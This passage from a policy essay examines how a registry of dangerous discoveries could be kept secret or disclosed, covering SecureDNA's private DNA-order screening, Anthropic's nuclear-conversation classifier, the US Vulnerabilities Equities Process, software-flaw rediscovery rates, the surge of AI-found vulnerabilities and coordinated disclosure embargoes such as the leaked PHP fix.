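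A public database would show attackers which sequences are dangerous and which orders a company is likely to stop, but companies cannot screen orders with a database they cannot access. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), based on workshops it held for the US government, describes this dilemma and ways to respond to it. IBBIS, which holds the restricted data from Microsoft's protein study, publishes a free screening tool together with its database. Publishing the database reveals little as long as it covers only pathogens that governments already regulate, because anyone can look up their sequences. It would reveal more if the database grew to include dangerous genes from unregulated organisms, because attackers would no longer have to search for them.

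The other response is SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation. It uses cryptography to compare a DNA order with a hazard list that the company filling the order cannot read. Its designers include Kevin Esvelt, who argues against looking for pandemic viruses on the premise that attackers do not already know which virus to choose.

### How SecureDNA works

Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain the design in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* by starting with a simple method and fixing its faults. If the company sent the order itself to whoever held the database, the customer could lose a trade secret. Both sides could instead put their sequences through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse, and compare the results. But short pieces of DNA are easy to guess, so either side could hash many guesses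 and see which results matched. A secret key does not solve this if both sides have it, because both can still test guesses.

SecureDNA therefore gives the key to separate computers, called key servers, which apply it to data they cannot read. They also limit how many pieces a company can check, which makes guessing impractical. An order goes through six steps:

1. The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some of them only 30 base pairs (letters of DNA) long. An order of 1,000 base pairs contains 971 pieces of that length.
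2. The software hashes each piece and disguises the result with a random number, called a mask.
3. Several key servers each apply their own share of the key to the disguised piece and return an answer.
4. The software combines the answers and removes the mask, which leaves the piece transformed by the whole key.
5. It sends the transformed piece to a database server, which holds a hazard list transformed with the same key and looks for an exact match.
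6. The database server accepts the order, denies it or raises an alert. It also returns a signed and dated record of which version of the list it used.

The last step lets a company prove that it screened an order against a current list. The company can overrule a denial, but a denial is final when the DNA would be made on a machine in the customer's own laboratory.

The transformation destroys any resemblance between similar sequences, so the database server cannot look for near matches. The list's maintainers have to predict dangerous variants and add them as separate entries. They also remove any piece that appears in harmless organisms, to avoid false alarms.

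### The calculation with small numbers

The following toy version works modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 81 becomes 12. The exponents work modulo 11, because 3 to the power 11 leaves a remainder of 1 and the powers of 3 then repeat.

The item is 3, and the two key servers hold shares of 2 and 3, which add up to a key of 5. The company chooses 4 as its mask. The curator, who adds hazards to the list, has already put the same item through the same servers with a mask of 2.

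| Step | Company's order | Curator's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the item | 3^4 = 81, which becomes 12 | 3^2 = 9 |
| First server applies its share, 2 | 12^2 becomes 6 | 9^2 becomes 12 |
| Second server applies its share, 3 | 12^3 becomes 3 | 9^3 becomes 16 |
| Multiply the answers | 6 × 3 = 18 | 12 × 16 becomes 8 |
| Remove the mask | 18^3 becomes 13 | 8^6 becomes 13 |

Both sides reach 13, so the database server reports a match. The result is the same as 3^5, the item raised to the power of the whole key, although neither side knows that the key is 5. The company's exponent of 3 cancels its mask because 4 × 3 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. An item that is not on the list gives a different result. For example, 2 becomes 9.

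The servers cannot determine from the number 12 that the company's item was 3, because any item in the system except 1 would produce 12 with a suitable mask. For example, an item of 9 with a mask of 2 also produces 12.

Anyone could break the toy version by trying all ten possible keys. The real scheme prevents this by using far larger numbers. One standard system that Baum and colleagues suggest replaces the number 11 with a 76-digit number. The real software also hashes each piece of DNA into a member of this system before masking it.

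In the toy version the shares add up, so both servers have to take part. SecureDNA uses Shamir secret sharing, which needs only some of the servers. If any two servers are to be enough, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each server holds one point on the line. Two points fix the line, but one point gives no information about where the line crosses the axis. If the scheme needs three servers, it uses a curve that takes three points to fix.

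Baum and colleagues give an example of a system with five key servers, any three of which can process an order. The system keeps working if two fail, and a thief has to break into three to get the key. If each server had a 5 per cent chance of a break-in during a given period (an invented figure) and the break-ins were independent, the chance of the key being stolen would be about 0.1 per cent. It would be higher if all five servers ran the same faulty software. The servers regularly replace their shares of the key, so shares stolen at different times cannot be combined.

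### Who learns what

| Participant | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | The order, and whether any of it matches | The rest of the hazard list, and the key |
| Each key server | How many pieces the company is checking | The order, the list and the results |
| Database server | The length of the order, which transformed entries match, and possibly whether two orders share a piece | The actual sequences in the order or on the list |
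| Curator | The hazards that the curator adds | Customers' orders, and the key |

These protections assume that participants follow the procedure, though the designers describe ways to guard against some that do not. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses in the protections around the database, and the developers adopted its main recommended fix in a new version.

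When Baum and colleagues wrote their paper, every hazard in the database was already public. They hoped to add secret ones after further security testing. Only the researcher who reported a hazard and one approved curator would know what it was. The paper therefore shows that the method can keep customers' orders private at a useful speed, but not that it has kept a new hazard secret.

### Performance and current use

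The developers tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. It would have denied 0.41 per cent of the genes. The developers investigated the matches and found no random false alarms, but they counted a denial as correct even when the gene came from a relative of a listed hazard rather than the hazard itself. More than a third of the denied genes were of this kind. Because the test measured only how often the system stopped harmless orders, it does not show how often the system would miss dangerous ones.

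The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run and could screen ten billion base pairs in that time. The developers estimated that $50,000 of hardware would be enough to check all the DNA synthesized worldwide for the next five years. A typical check took less time than loading a web page, so neither cost nor delay is a strong reason for a company to refuse to screen.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists SecureDNA among the screening tools that companies can use. There seems to be no public count of how many companies use it. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers have screening that outsiders can identify.

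A US policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that screen orders (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover other buyers, whom the policy leaves out. A registry would face a similar difficulty, because its blocking list would protect people only if suppliers had a reason to use it.

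Exact matching will also become less useful as AI improves. Baum and colleagues expect AI tools to design harmful proteins whose sequences aren't on any list. They suggest letting people use such tools only through the developer's computers and adding any hazardous designs to the database.

### The nuclear classifier

Some dangers have no fixed sequence to match. A person can ask an AI system for help with a nuclear weapon in many different ways, and most conversations about nuclear physics are harmless. The people who can best tell the difference know classified facts they cannot share with an AI company.

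Anthropic dealt with this problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that was useful to Anthropic and classified at a low enough level to share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

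Anthropic could not show the agency its users' private conversations, so it generated more than 300 artificial ones for testing, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic made improvements and repeated the process. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

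Those percentages imply that about 73 per cent of the test conversations were concerning. If there were 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A system that flags none of 80 harmless conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent, which would matter a great deal in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Anthropic had started using the classifier on a limited share of Claude conversations. The classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East, but a second system that reviewed flagged conversations in groups classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that the company had switched it on. Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate for real conversations.

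The classifier can recognise a request worded in a new way, which exact matching cannot do. But it gives the secret less protection than SecureDNA's design would, because Anthropic's staff can read the warning signs and might infer something from them. A registry's custodian could use blind matching for hazards it can describe exactly, such as a part number or a sequence. For the rest, it could write a less sensitive list of warning signs and give it to a few trusted companies.

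### Why people still have to judge new hazards

Computers can match an order against a hazard list without anyone involved in the order seeing the list. But assessors deciding whether a new hazard belongs on the list need to see the details that are hidden during matching. Similarly, people with classified knowledge had to choose the warning signs for the nuclear classifier and check the labels.

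Experts disagree about such judgments even when they can discuss them openly. According to EBRC, some screening tools treat a sequence from a regulated pathogen as harmless unless there is evidence of danger, while others treat it as dangerous unless there is evidence that it is safe. When NIST, the US standards agency, made its first test for screening tools, the tools did not flag many of the sequences NIST expected them to. The official definition covered those sequences because of the organism they came from, but the developers did not consider them dangerous. NIST rebuilt the test with clearer examples, and every participating developer then passed.

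SecureDNA's *Securing Global Biotechnology* describes an alternative to the single curator, in which a minimum number of authorised experts must agree before they add a secret hazard to the list. As in an earlier example, suppose that each expert recognises 80 per cent of real hazards and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false ones. If two out of three must agree and their errors are independent, the panel accepts about 90 per cent of real hazards and 3 per cent of false ones. The panel is better than one curator on both counts, but two more people know the secret.

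The experts need time to decide, but an attacker may act as soon as a danger becomes known. When a new public threat appears, SecureDNA's staff immediately add all of its pieces, then later replace them with a carefully checked selection. A registry could similarly block a suspected hazard provisionally. The block would end on a fixed date unless the experts confirmed it.

### Contesting an entry that users cannot see

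If the list blocks harmless work by mistake, the customer can't point to the error. SecureDNA partly solves this for scientists who have permission to work with a hazard. Their institution's biosafety officer can approve an exemption, which the scientist sends with the order and confirms with a physical security key or a one-time code. A laboratory developing a poultry vaccine could get bird flu sequences this way without arguing over each order. Scientists can also ask for an exemption for a particular sequence that matched the list by chance.

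An exemption lets one customer past an entry but does not correct the entry for anyone else. If the entry is secret, the local biosafety officer would not know why the system had blocked the order, so someone who has read the entry should make the decision.

A registry could give each refused customer a case number and the version number of the list that blocked the order. The customer would explain to a reviewer why the order was harmless and show them the disputed part of the order, because the database server cannot read it. The reviewer would then correct the list entry for everyone, exempt this customer or uphold the refusal, under the same rules as for appeals by refused readers.

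Refusing a DNA order can reveal that it matches a secret hazard. SecureDNA shows companies which parts of an order match a public hazard. If a registry did this for public hazards only, a customer refused without an explanation could infer that the hazard was secret. The custodian could avoid this by giving every refused customer the same short notice and leaving explanations to the reviewer, who would first confirm the customer's identity. Scientists whose orders matched a public hazard would then wait longer to find out why they were refused.

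The number of disputes should be manageable. Baum and colleagues estimated that their system would deny fewer than 100 DNA orders a day worldwide. If customers contested a tenth of 100 daily denials and each case took two hours to review (both invented figures), reviews would take 20 hours a day, enough work for about three full-time reviewers.

Some customers will change their plans without complaining, so the custodian also needs to look for mistakes itself. It can test each entry against a large collection of items known to be harmless, as SecureDNA does, and extend the yearly recheck of refused readers to refused orders. NIST uses feedback from DNA companies to remove from its test any sequences that turn out not to be dangerous. People have more reason to challenge a false entry in a blocking list than one in a registry they only read, because the blocking list can stop harmless work.

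## Deciding whether to keep a danger secret or disclose it

A blocking list can stop some misuse while a hazard stays secret, but for other defences, someone has to tell the people who will build them about the hazard. The custodian then has to choose whether to keep an entry closed or disclose it. US government agencies face a similar choice when they discover a zero-day flaw in software. They can report it to the software's maker, which can then protect its users, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. Since 2010 they have had a formal procedure for choosing, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the outcome.

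### How US agencies decide

The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) is the procedure's public charter. It favours disclosing a security flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. The White House defended these exceptions that year, arguing that the government needs a way to act against very capable adversaries who might otherwise go undiscovered.

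The National Security Council oversees the process and the NSA runs its secretariat. Ten departments and offices sit on the review board. Some of them hack foreign computers and others protect American ones, while the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, does both. A decision goes through these steps:

1. An agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It describes the flaw to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
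2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. They have five business days to state whether the decision would affect their work and whether they agree with the recommendation.
4. If they disagree, their experts discuss the flaw. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot.
5. An agency that disputes the result can appeal through the National Security Council.
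6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally has seven business days to tell the maker. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders every year until the flaw becomes public or someone fixes it.

If an agency learns that a foreign government or criminals are exploiting a flaw the board has kept secret, its members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

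Under the charter, the board should consider defensive factors, including how many people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether the maker would produce a fix that users would install. It should weigh these against how useful the flaw is for intelligence or police work and whether the agencies have another way to get the same result. It should also consider relations with industry and other countries.

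The charter does not assign weights to these factors. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*). Even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from a flaw in its own code, because other companies build that code into medical devices and banking machines without Microsoft knowing.

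The board has options between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. It can tell selected organisations how to protect themselves, limit how agencies use the flaw, or let the maker find out indirectly. A registry could often do the first, as with the bamboo screens in Bangladesh.

Agencies do not have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms, although they must report how many they leave out. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers has good reason to demand such an agreement. The exemption can therefore cover flaws that other buyers already know about, which are among the most dangerous to leave unpatched.

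Having good rules did not guarantee that agencies would follow them. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, and it did so internally. The process was classified until 2014, so outsiders could not tell that it was barely operating.

### What the public figures leave out

US law requires the Director of National Intelligence to report to Congress every year on the process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. According to the text on congress.wiki, a classified report must give the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review, the number they disclosed to each maker, and the number they excluded from review. A public appendix need only give the number of flaws the government disclosed and the number of those it knows have been patched.

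The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 security flaws that agencies disclosed in fiscal year 2023. They disclosed 29 on first submission and the other ten after keeping them secret in earlier years. The government did not know how many of the 39 had been patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. The office had released no other such appendix when Zero Day covered this one in early 2025, although the requirement went back to 2018.

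The public figures do not show whether the process favours disclosure, because they omit the number of flaws the agencies kept secret. Officials had previously claimed that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. If the 29 new flaws disclosed in 2023 were 90 per cent of the new flaws reviewed that year, the agencies kept about three secret, but if they were only half, the agencies kept 29.

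The ten reconsidered flaws suggest that the agencies held more than a handful. At three a year, they would have needed more than three years to accumulate ten, and they probably didn't disclose everything they had. But they may have reviewed more flaws in the past, so this is weak evidence about how often they chose secrecy. Research by Jason Healey of Columbia University, mentioned in Just Security, estimates that the NSA holds only a few dozen.

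The appendix also omits how long the agencies kept those ten flaws and why they released them. If they did so because other people had started using the flaws, disclosing that reason would have taught the public something about the risks of secrecy. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, complained that the public doesn't know how often agencies with an interest in hacking outvote those responsible for defence, or how many decisions follow an appeal. Kenway and Garcia (2021) had already concluded in *To Patch or Not to Patch* that the process lacked accountability and public trust.

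The missing patch count may matter most to someone designing a registry. Disclosure protects people only if someone acts on it, so a custodian should record what defenders did after each disclosure and publish that with the numbers of entries it kept, disclosed and exempted from review.

### How often other people find the same flaw

Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, went unnoticed for about two years. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. If rediscovery like this is common, an agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves the public exposed to anyone else who finds it. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how common rediscovery was.

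*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined a private collection of just over 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. A group of researchers had built them between 2002 and 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given stockpile. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

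In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied flaws reported to the makers of two web browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. Of more than 2,600 flaws, 12.7 per cent had been reported by at least two different parties. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798), 21.9 per cent for Android (77 of 352) and 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL (2 of 57).

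The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper, published three months earlier, gave a higher rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 per cent a year, as Naked Security reported. It wrongly counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system generated, along with repeat reports from the same person. After outside feedback, Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand and posted their data online. They also removed a thought experiment about flaws held by intelligence agencies. The first version's abstract had suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

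The studies disagree mainly because they counted different things. RAND studied flaws that skilled researchers kept secret, and counted a flaw as rediscovered only once it became public. It would have missed a foreign spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet, so its figure probably understates how often others knew. Herr and colleagues studied popular software whose makers often pay for reports, which encourages many people to search the same code. Their method could detect a second discovery only before the flaw became public, because after that people had little reason to report it again.

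Like the risk of a leak, the chance of rediscovery grows over time. If it is *r* each year, the chance of rediscovery within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Within one year | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 5.7% | 25% | 44% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, corrected) | 12.7% | 49% | 74% |
| 15% (low end of their first version) | 15% | 56% | 80% |

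An agency with 30 secret flaws could therefore expect other people to know about eight of them after five years at the lowest rate, or 17 at the highest. The table assumes a constant rate, which the data do not support. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. In RAND's collection, about a quarter of the exploits did not last 18 months, whereas a steady 5.7 per cent rate would take nearly five years to remove a quarter of a stockpile. Part of that gap may be due to makers who happened to remove flaws when they rewrote their software.

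People drew opposite lessons from these results. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stockpile. Trey Herr told CyberScoop that with a rediscovery rate as high as the one he found, agencies should keep fewer flaws secret or examine each one more aggressively.

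### How AI has changed the odds

Those rates come from a period when people did most of the searching for flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds software flaws on its own, and gave selected organisations early access so that they could fix their products. The model found thousands of serious flaws, some in decades-old code, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. A slide from a Microsoft meeting listed 90 critical and 141 important flaws that the model had found in one product in one month, according to a ProPublica story republished by Techdirt. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

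People who use similar AI models also tend to find the same flaws at the same time. In May 2026 Willy Tarreau, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), proposed guidance that would require people to treat any bug they found with AI as public. His reason was that the kernel's security team kept seeing several researchers find the same bug, "often on the same day". Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another senior developer, approved the wording. Under the guidance, reporters would still withhold the code that triggers the bug and offer it to the maintainers privately.

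This guidance reflects one team's experience with code that anyone can read, so it does not give a rate for all software. But it undermines the assumption that discoveries are independent. Herr and colleagues similarly argued that when older automatic tools were widely available, attackers were more likely to use them too.

Attackers with AI tools may need only a rough hint to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. He could have exploited it well before the public fix arrived. Such agents make a pointer in a registry more dangerous. In the earlier break-even example, attackers who stole a pointer had a 30 per cent chance of working out the rest. If AI raises that to 90 per cent, the chance of a harmful leak rises from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent, almost as high as the 5 per cent for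 a full entry. An AI agent can check a software flaw within minutes by trying it, so the increase will probably be smaller for technologies that need laboratory tests.

The US process is too slow for discoveries like these. Its three main deadlines add up to 13 business days, not counting time the agencies spend arguing. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it may not reconsider the decision for a year, and by then several other groups may have found the flaw.

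*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that AI-driven discovery demands changes to how the government decides which software flaws to keep secret for its hacking operations. This is hard to dispute for any flaw that a public AI model can find. The board that makes these decisions could start by presuming that someone else already knows about such a flaw, and require any agency that wants to keep it secret to show why that is unlikely. The board could also review the flaws it has kept whenever a much stronger model comes out, instead of once a year.

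More flaws also mean more decisions. Just Security earlier examined a proposal to disclose flaws to companies in bulk, which might help them see patterns in their mistakes. It warned that if the board also reviewed flaws in bulk, each would get less scrutiny. One way to avoid this is to disclose flaws by default and have the board review only the few that an agency asks to keep secret.

Disclosing a flaw does not fix it. Hendrix and Faler describe a week of outages at Microsoft, Apple, a large bank and two US agencies, which suggests that the rush to patch was itself breaking systems. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) reported in July that the US government had launched a clearinghouse to help companies share and fix flaws found by AI. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller,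 2026) thought that officials had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

When flaws are plentiful, an agency gives up less by disclosing one, because it can soon find another to use. But attackers can find another as well, so each fix protects people less until the makers have worked through the backlog. Even so, the case for keeping flaws secret has weakened overall, because they now stay secret for much less time.

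### Where the comparison with future technologies fails

Someone who finds a software flaw can usually report it to a company that can repair every copy of its product. Many future technologies will have no such company. If someone discovers a cheap way to make a terrible weapon, nobody can send out an update that stops it from working. Publishing the discovery would help attackers immediately, while defenders might need years to respond. The US charter's preference for disclosure would be dangerous for such an entry.

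Some entries will still resemble software flaws in that someone can fix them. The Microsoft researchers who found the weakness in DNA screening, for example, knew which companies could fix it. The custodian should therefore first ask whether anyone can remove the danger and, if so, tell them promptly unless there is a specific reason not to.

US agencies keep software flaws secret because they want to use them, so an agency that argues for secrecy has a stake in the result. A foundation that only wants to prevent a catastrophe doesn't have this source of bias, but the conflict could return if a national government holds the registry and its armed forces want to use an entry. Lawfare pointed out in 2017 that several other countries were probably keeping zero-days without any process for weighing the risks to the public, and they might treat future dangers the same way.

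Secrecy is easier to reverse than disclosure. In 2023, US agencies released ten flaws they had previously kept secret, but nobody can withdraw information about a danger once it is published. This favours secrecy when the custodian is unsure and no fix exists, provided that somebody is using the time to prepare.

### Estimating rediscovery for a registry

Neither of the 2017 rates applies to future technologies, because thousands of people search the same browser for the same kinds of mistake, while a hazard in a registry may depend on an unusual combination of ideas. The custodian can estimate its own rate by recording when each entry first appears in public. If it watches 50 entries for four years and five become public, the rate is about 2.5 per cent a year. Like RAND's figure, this estimate would miss anyone who found a hazard and kept quiet.

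A more direct test is to ask an AI system that has never seen the entry to look for hazards in the same field, using only public information. The custodian would have to run the test on its own secure computers and destroy any new dangerous details the system produces. If the system finds the hazard in six of 20 attempts, outsiders with similar tools can probably find it too.

Finding the secret in the test would show that it is fragile, but failure to find it would be much less informative. After 20 unsuccessful attempts, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance would be too high for the secret to be safe if many people were looking, because 100 independent groups making one attempt each would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

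### Choosing between silence, selected defenders and publication

The break-even calculation for recording a hazard left out time, which is often the deciding factor in whether to disclose it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a defence would take three years to build if the custodian published the hazard and everyone could help, and six years if it told only a small group of vetted defenders. If it told nobody, no defence would be built.

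The table gives the average number of years, over the next 20, in which attackers would know of the hazard but the defence would not be ready. It assumes a steady rate of rediscovery and no leaks.

| Yearly chance that attackers rediscover it | Tell nobody | Tell selected defenders | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 8.2 years | 0.9 years | 3 years |
| 15% | 14.1 years | 2.2 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 18.6 years | 4.6 years | 3 years |

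If *T* is the number of years without a defence, *r* is the yearly chance of rediscovery and λ is −ln(1 − *r*), the exposure under secrecy is *T* − (1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*) / λ years. Publication gives three years of exposure because attackers learn of the hazard immediately. In this example, telling selected defenders is better than publication if *r* is below about 23 per cent.

Leaks lower that threshold, whether they come from an insider or from a theft like the Shadow Brokers'. If a hazard has a 15 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year and its registry entry has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaking, attackers have a 23.5 per cent chance of learning of it each year, which is enough to remove the advantage of secrecy.

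The comparison overstates the case for publication because it treats all attackers alike. If one unskilled person could use the hazard, the custodian should require a much higher rate of rediscovery before publishing.

Telling nobody gives the worst result in every row, even when rediscovery is rare. It would make sense only if no defence were possible, or if defenders could build one without knowing about the hazard. In most other cases the custodian should tell at least a few people who can start work on a defence, and repeat the AI test whenever a stronger model appears.

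## Releasing information under an embargo

Telling a few defenders first works only if they keep quiet until an agreed date. Security researchers have long practice with such embargoes, which they call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually takes five steps:

1. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker of the software.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw and confirms that it is real.
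3. A small circle prepares the fix. It can include companies that distribute the software or can block attacks on it.
4. A deadline limits how long this takes. It usually runs from the first report, and once it passes the finder may publish even if there is no fix.
5. The maker releases the fix, and the finder publishes the details then or some weeks later.

### Why finders set deadlines

Without a deadline, a maker can leave a flaw unfixed for years, because repairs cost money and customers cannot complain about a flaw they don't know about. Attackers may find it in the meantime.

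Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that publishing an unfixed flaw multiplied the chance of a fix on any given day by nearly two and a half. If that chance were 1 per cent for an unpublished flaw (an invented figure) and 2.5 per cent for a published one, makers would fix 26 per cent of unpublished flaws within 30 days, compared with 53 per cent of published ones.

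The study measured the effect of publication, not of a promise to publish later, and its data are from the early 2000s. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives software makers a 90-day deadline to fix the flaws it finds. It reported in February 2022 that makers took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. This is consistent with deadlines working, but there was no comparison group without a deadline, and makers may have sped up for other reasons.

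Repairs can be slow when nobody outside the team is waiting for them, as happened with PHP, the programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on which of several fixes would do the least damage, so work stopped and started for months. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that attackers could use the flaw to take over servers, and the team released a fix ten weeks later. A deadline in 2024 might have forced a decision, but the team also had a much stronger reason to hurry after Calif's report.

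### How the companies' rules differ

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets short deadlines for flaws that the company's AI models find. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadlines. The table compares both with Project Zero's policy as it stood in July 2025.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
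| Normal deadline | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | None |
| Deadline if attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | None, but OpenAI may publish |
| Extension | 14 days if a fix is nearly ready, or 3 for a flaw under attack | 14 days if the maker is making progress, or 7 for a flaw under attack | Not needed, since publication usually waits for the maker's consent |
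| Other exceptions | Earlier publication if both sides agree | Unresponsive makers, unusually complex repairs, flaws that affect many projects | Unresponsive makers, legal duties, protecting people's safety |
| Full details after a fix | 30 days later | Usually 30 days later | Usually when the maker agrees |

Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027; until then it allows 90 days. There is good reason to shorten the deadline, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. But the PHP repair would have missed a 30-day deadline by almost six weeks, and by four weeks even with the usual extension, though Anthropic could have made an exception for a complex repair. A registry's custodian that copies the shorter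 deadline should expect to make many exceptions, because building a defence against a new technology will rarely take as little as a month.

In all three policies, the finder decides whether to grant the maker more time. The maker can ask for an extension, and under OpenAI's policy can in effect delay publication by withholding consent, but no independent person rules on the request. A registry should have someone other than the custodian approve extensions, because a custodian may find it easier to extend secrecy than to defend a release.

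AI companies also have to avoid overwhelming the people who write the fixes. Anthropic agrees a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets similar conditions for a six-month trial in which AI companies could issue the standard identification numbers for flaws. A person must validate each finding, and the company must notify the software's maker before any public disclosure. If the maker does not take part in the numbering scheme, the company can publish a record after 72 hours unless another participant has already done so. Publishing this early could point attackers to an unfixed flaw, although the trial's rules also require companies to minimise avoidable exposure.

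### Gold Eagle and the risk of a central store

In July 2026 the US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help with the flood of reports. The Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA manage it, and companies join voluntarily, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. It is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, check that reported flaws are real, merge duplicates, rank what remains and speed up the distribution of fixes. It passes flaws to software makers through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University and does not replace ordinary disclosure.

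The experts Geller interviewed doubted officials' promises, but the PHP team's workload suggests that filtering reports would help. Between July and mid-October, the team worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and published 15 genuine flaws. However, a clearinghouse cannot make a small team write fixes faster. Companies also worried about their legal protection for sharing such information, which was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

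Collecting unfixed flaws in one place also creates a target for thieves. Suppose that 1,000 flaws arrive each month and makers take 45 days on average to fix one. If the clearinghouse keeps each report until the fix is out, it holds about 1,500 unfixed flaws (1,000 × 1.5 months). Without the clearinghouse, a thief would have to break into hundreds of companies to get them all. If the clearinghouse instead deletes each report after five days, when the maker already has it, it holds about 170. It could still recognize duplicates by keeping the product's name and a case number, and asking the maker whether a later report describes the same flaw.

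Duplicates like these would also help a registry that accepts reports from many institutions to estimate rediscovery.

### How the PHP embargo leaked

PHP's developers had to tell many organisations about the fix before its release because they publish source code, which others package for users. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) explains that the team needed Linux distributors and cloud hosts to deliver the fix, and firewall companies to protect sites that did not install it at once. OpenAI, which had reported the same underlying problem on the same day as Calif, contacted hosts that the team did not know, as did the security firm Wiz. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) quotes a PHP Foundation board member who put the number of vendors at close to 100.

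They planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October. On the previous Friday, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his company found the flaw that night by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt. Chainguard received the full details on Saturday.

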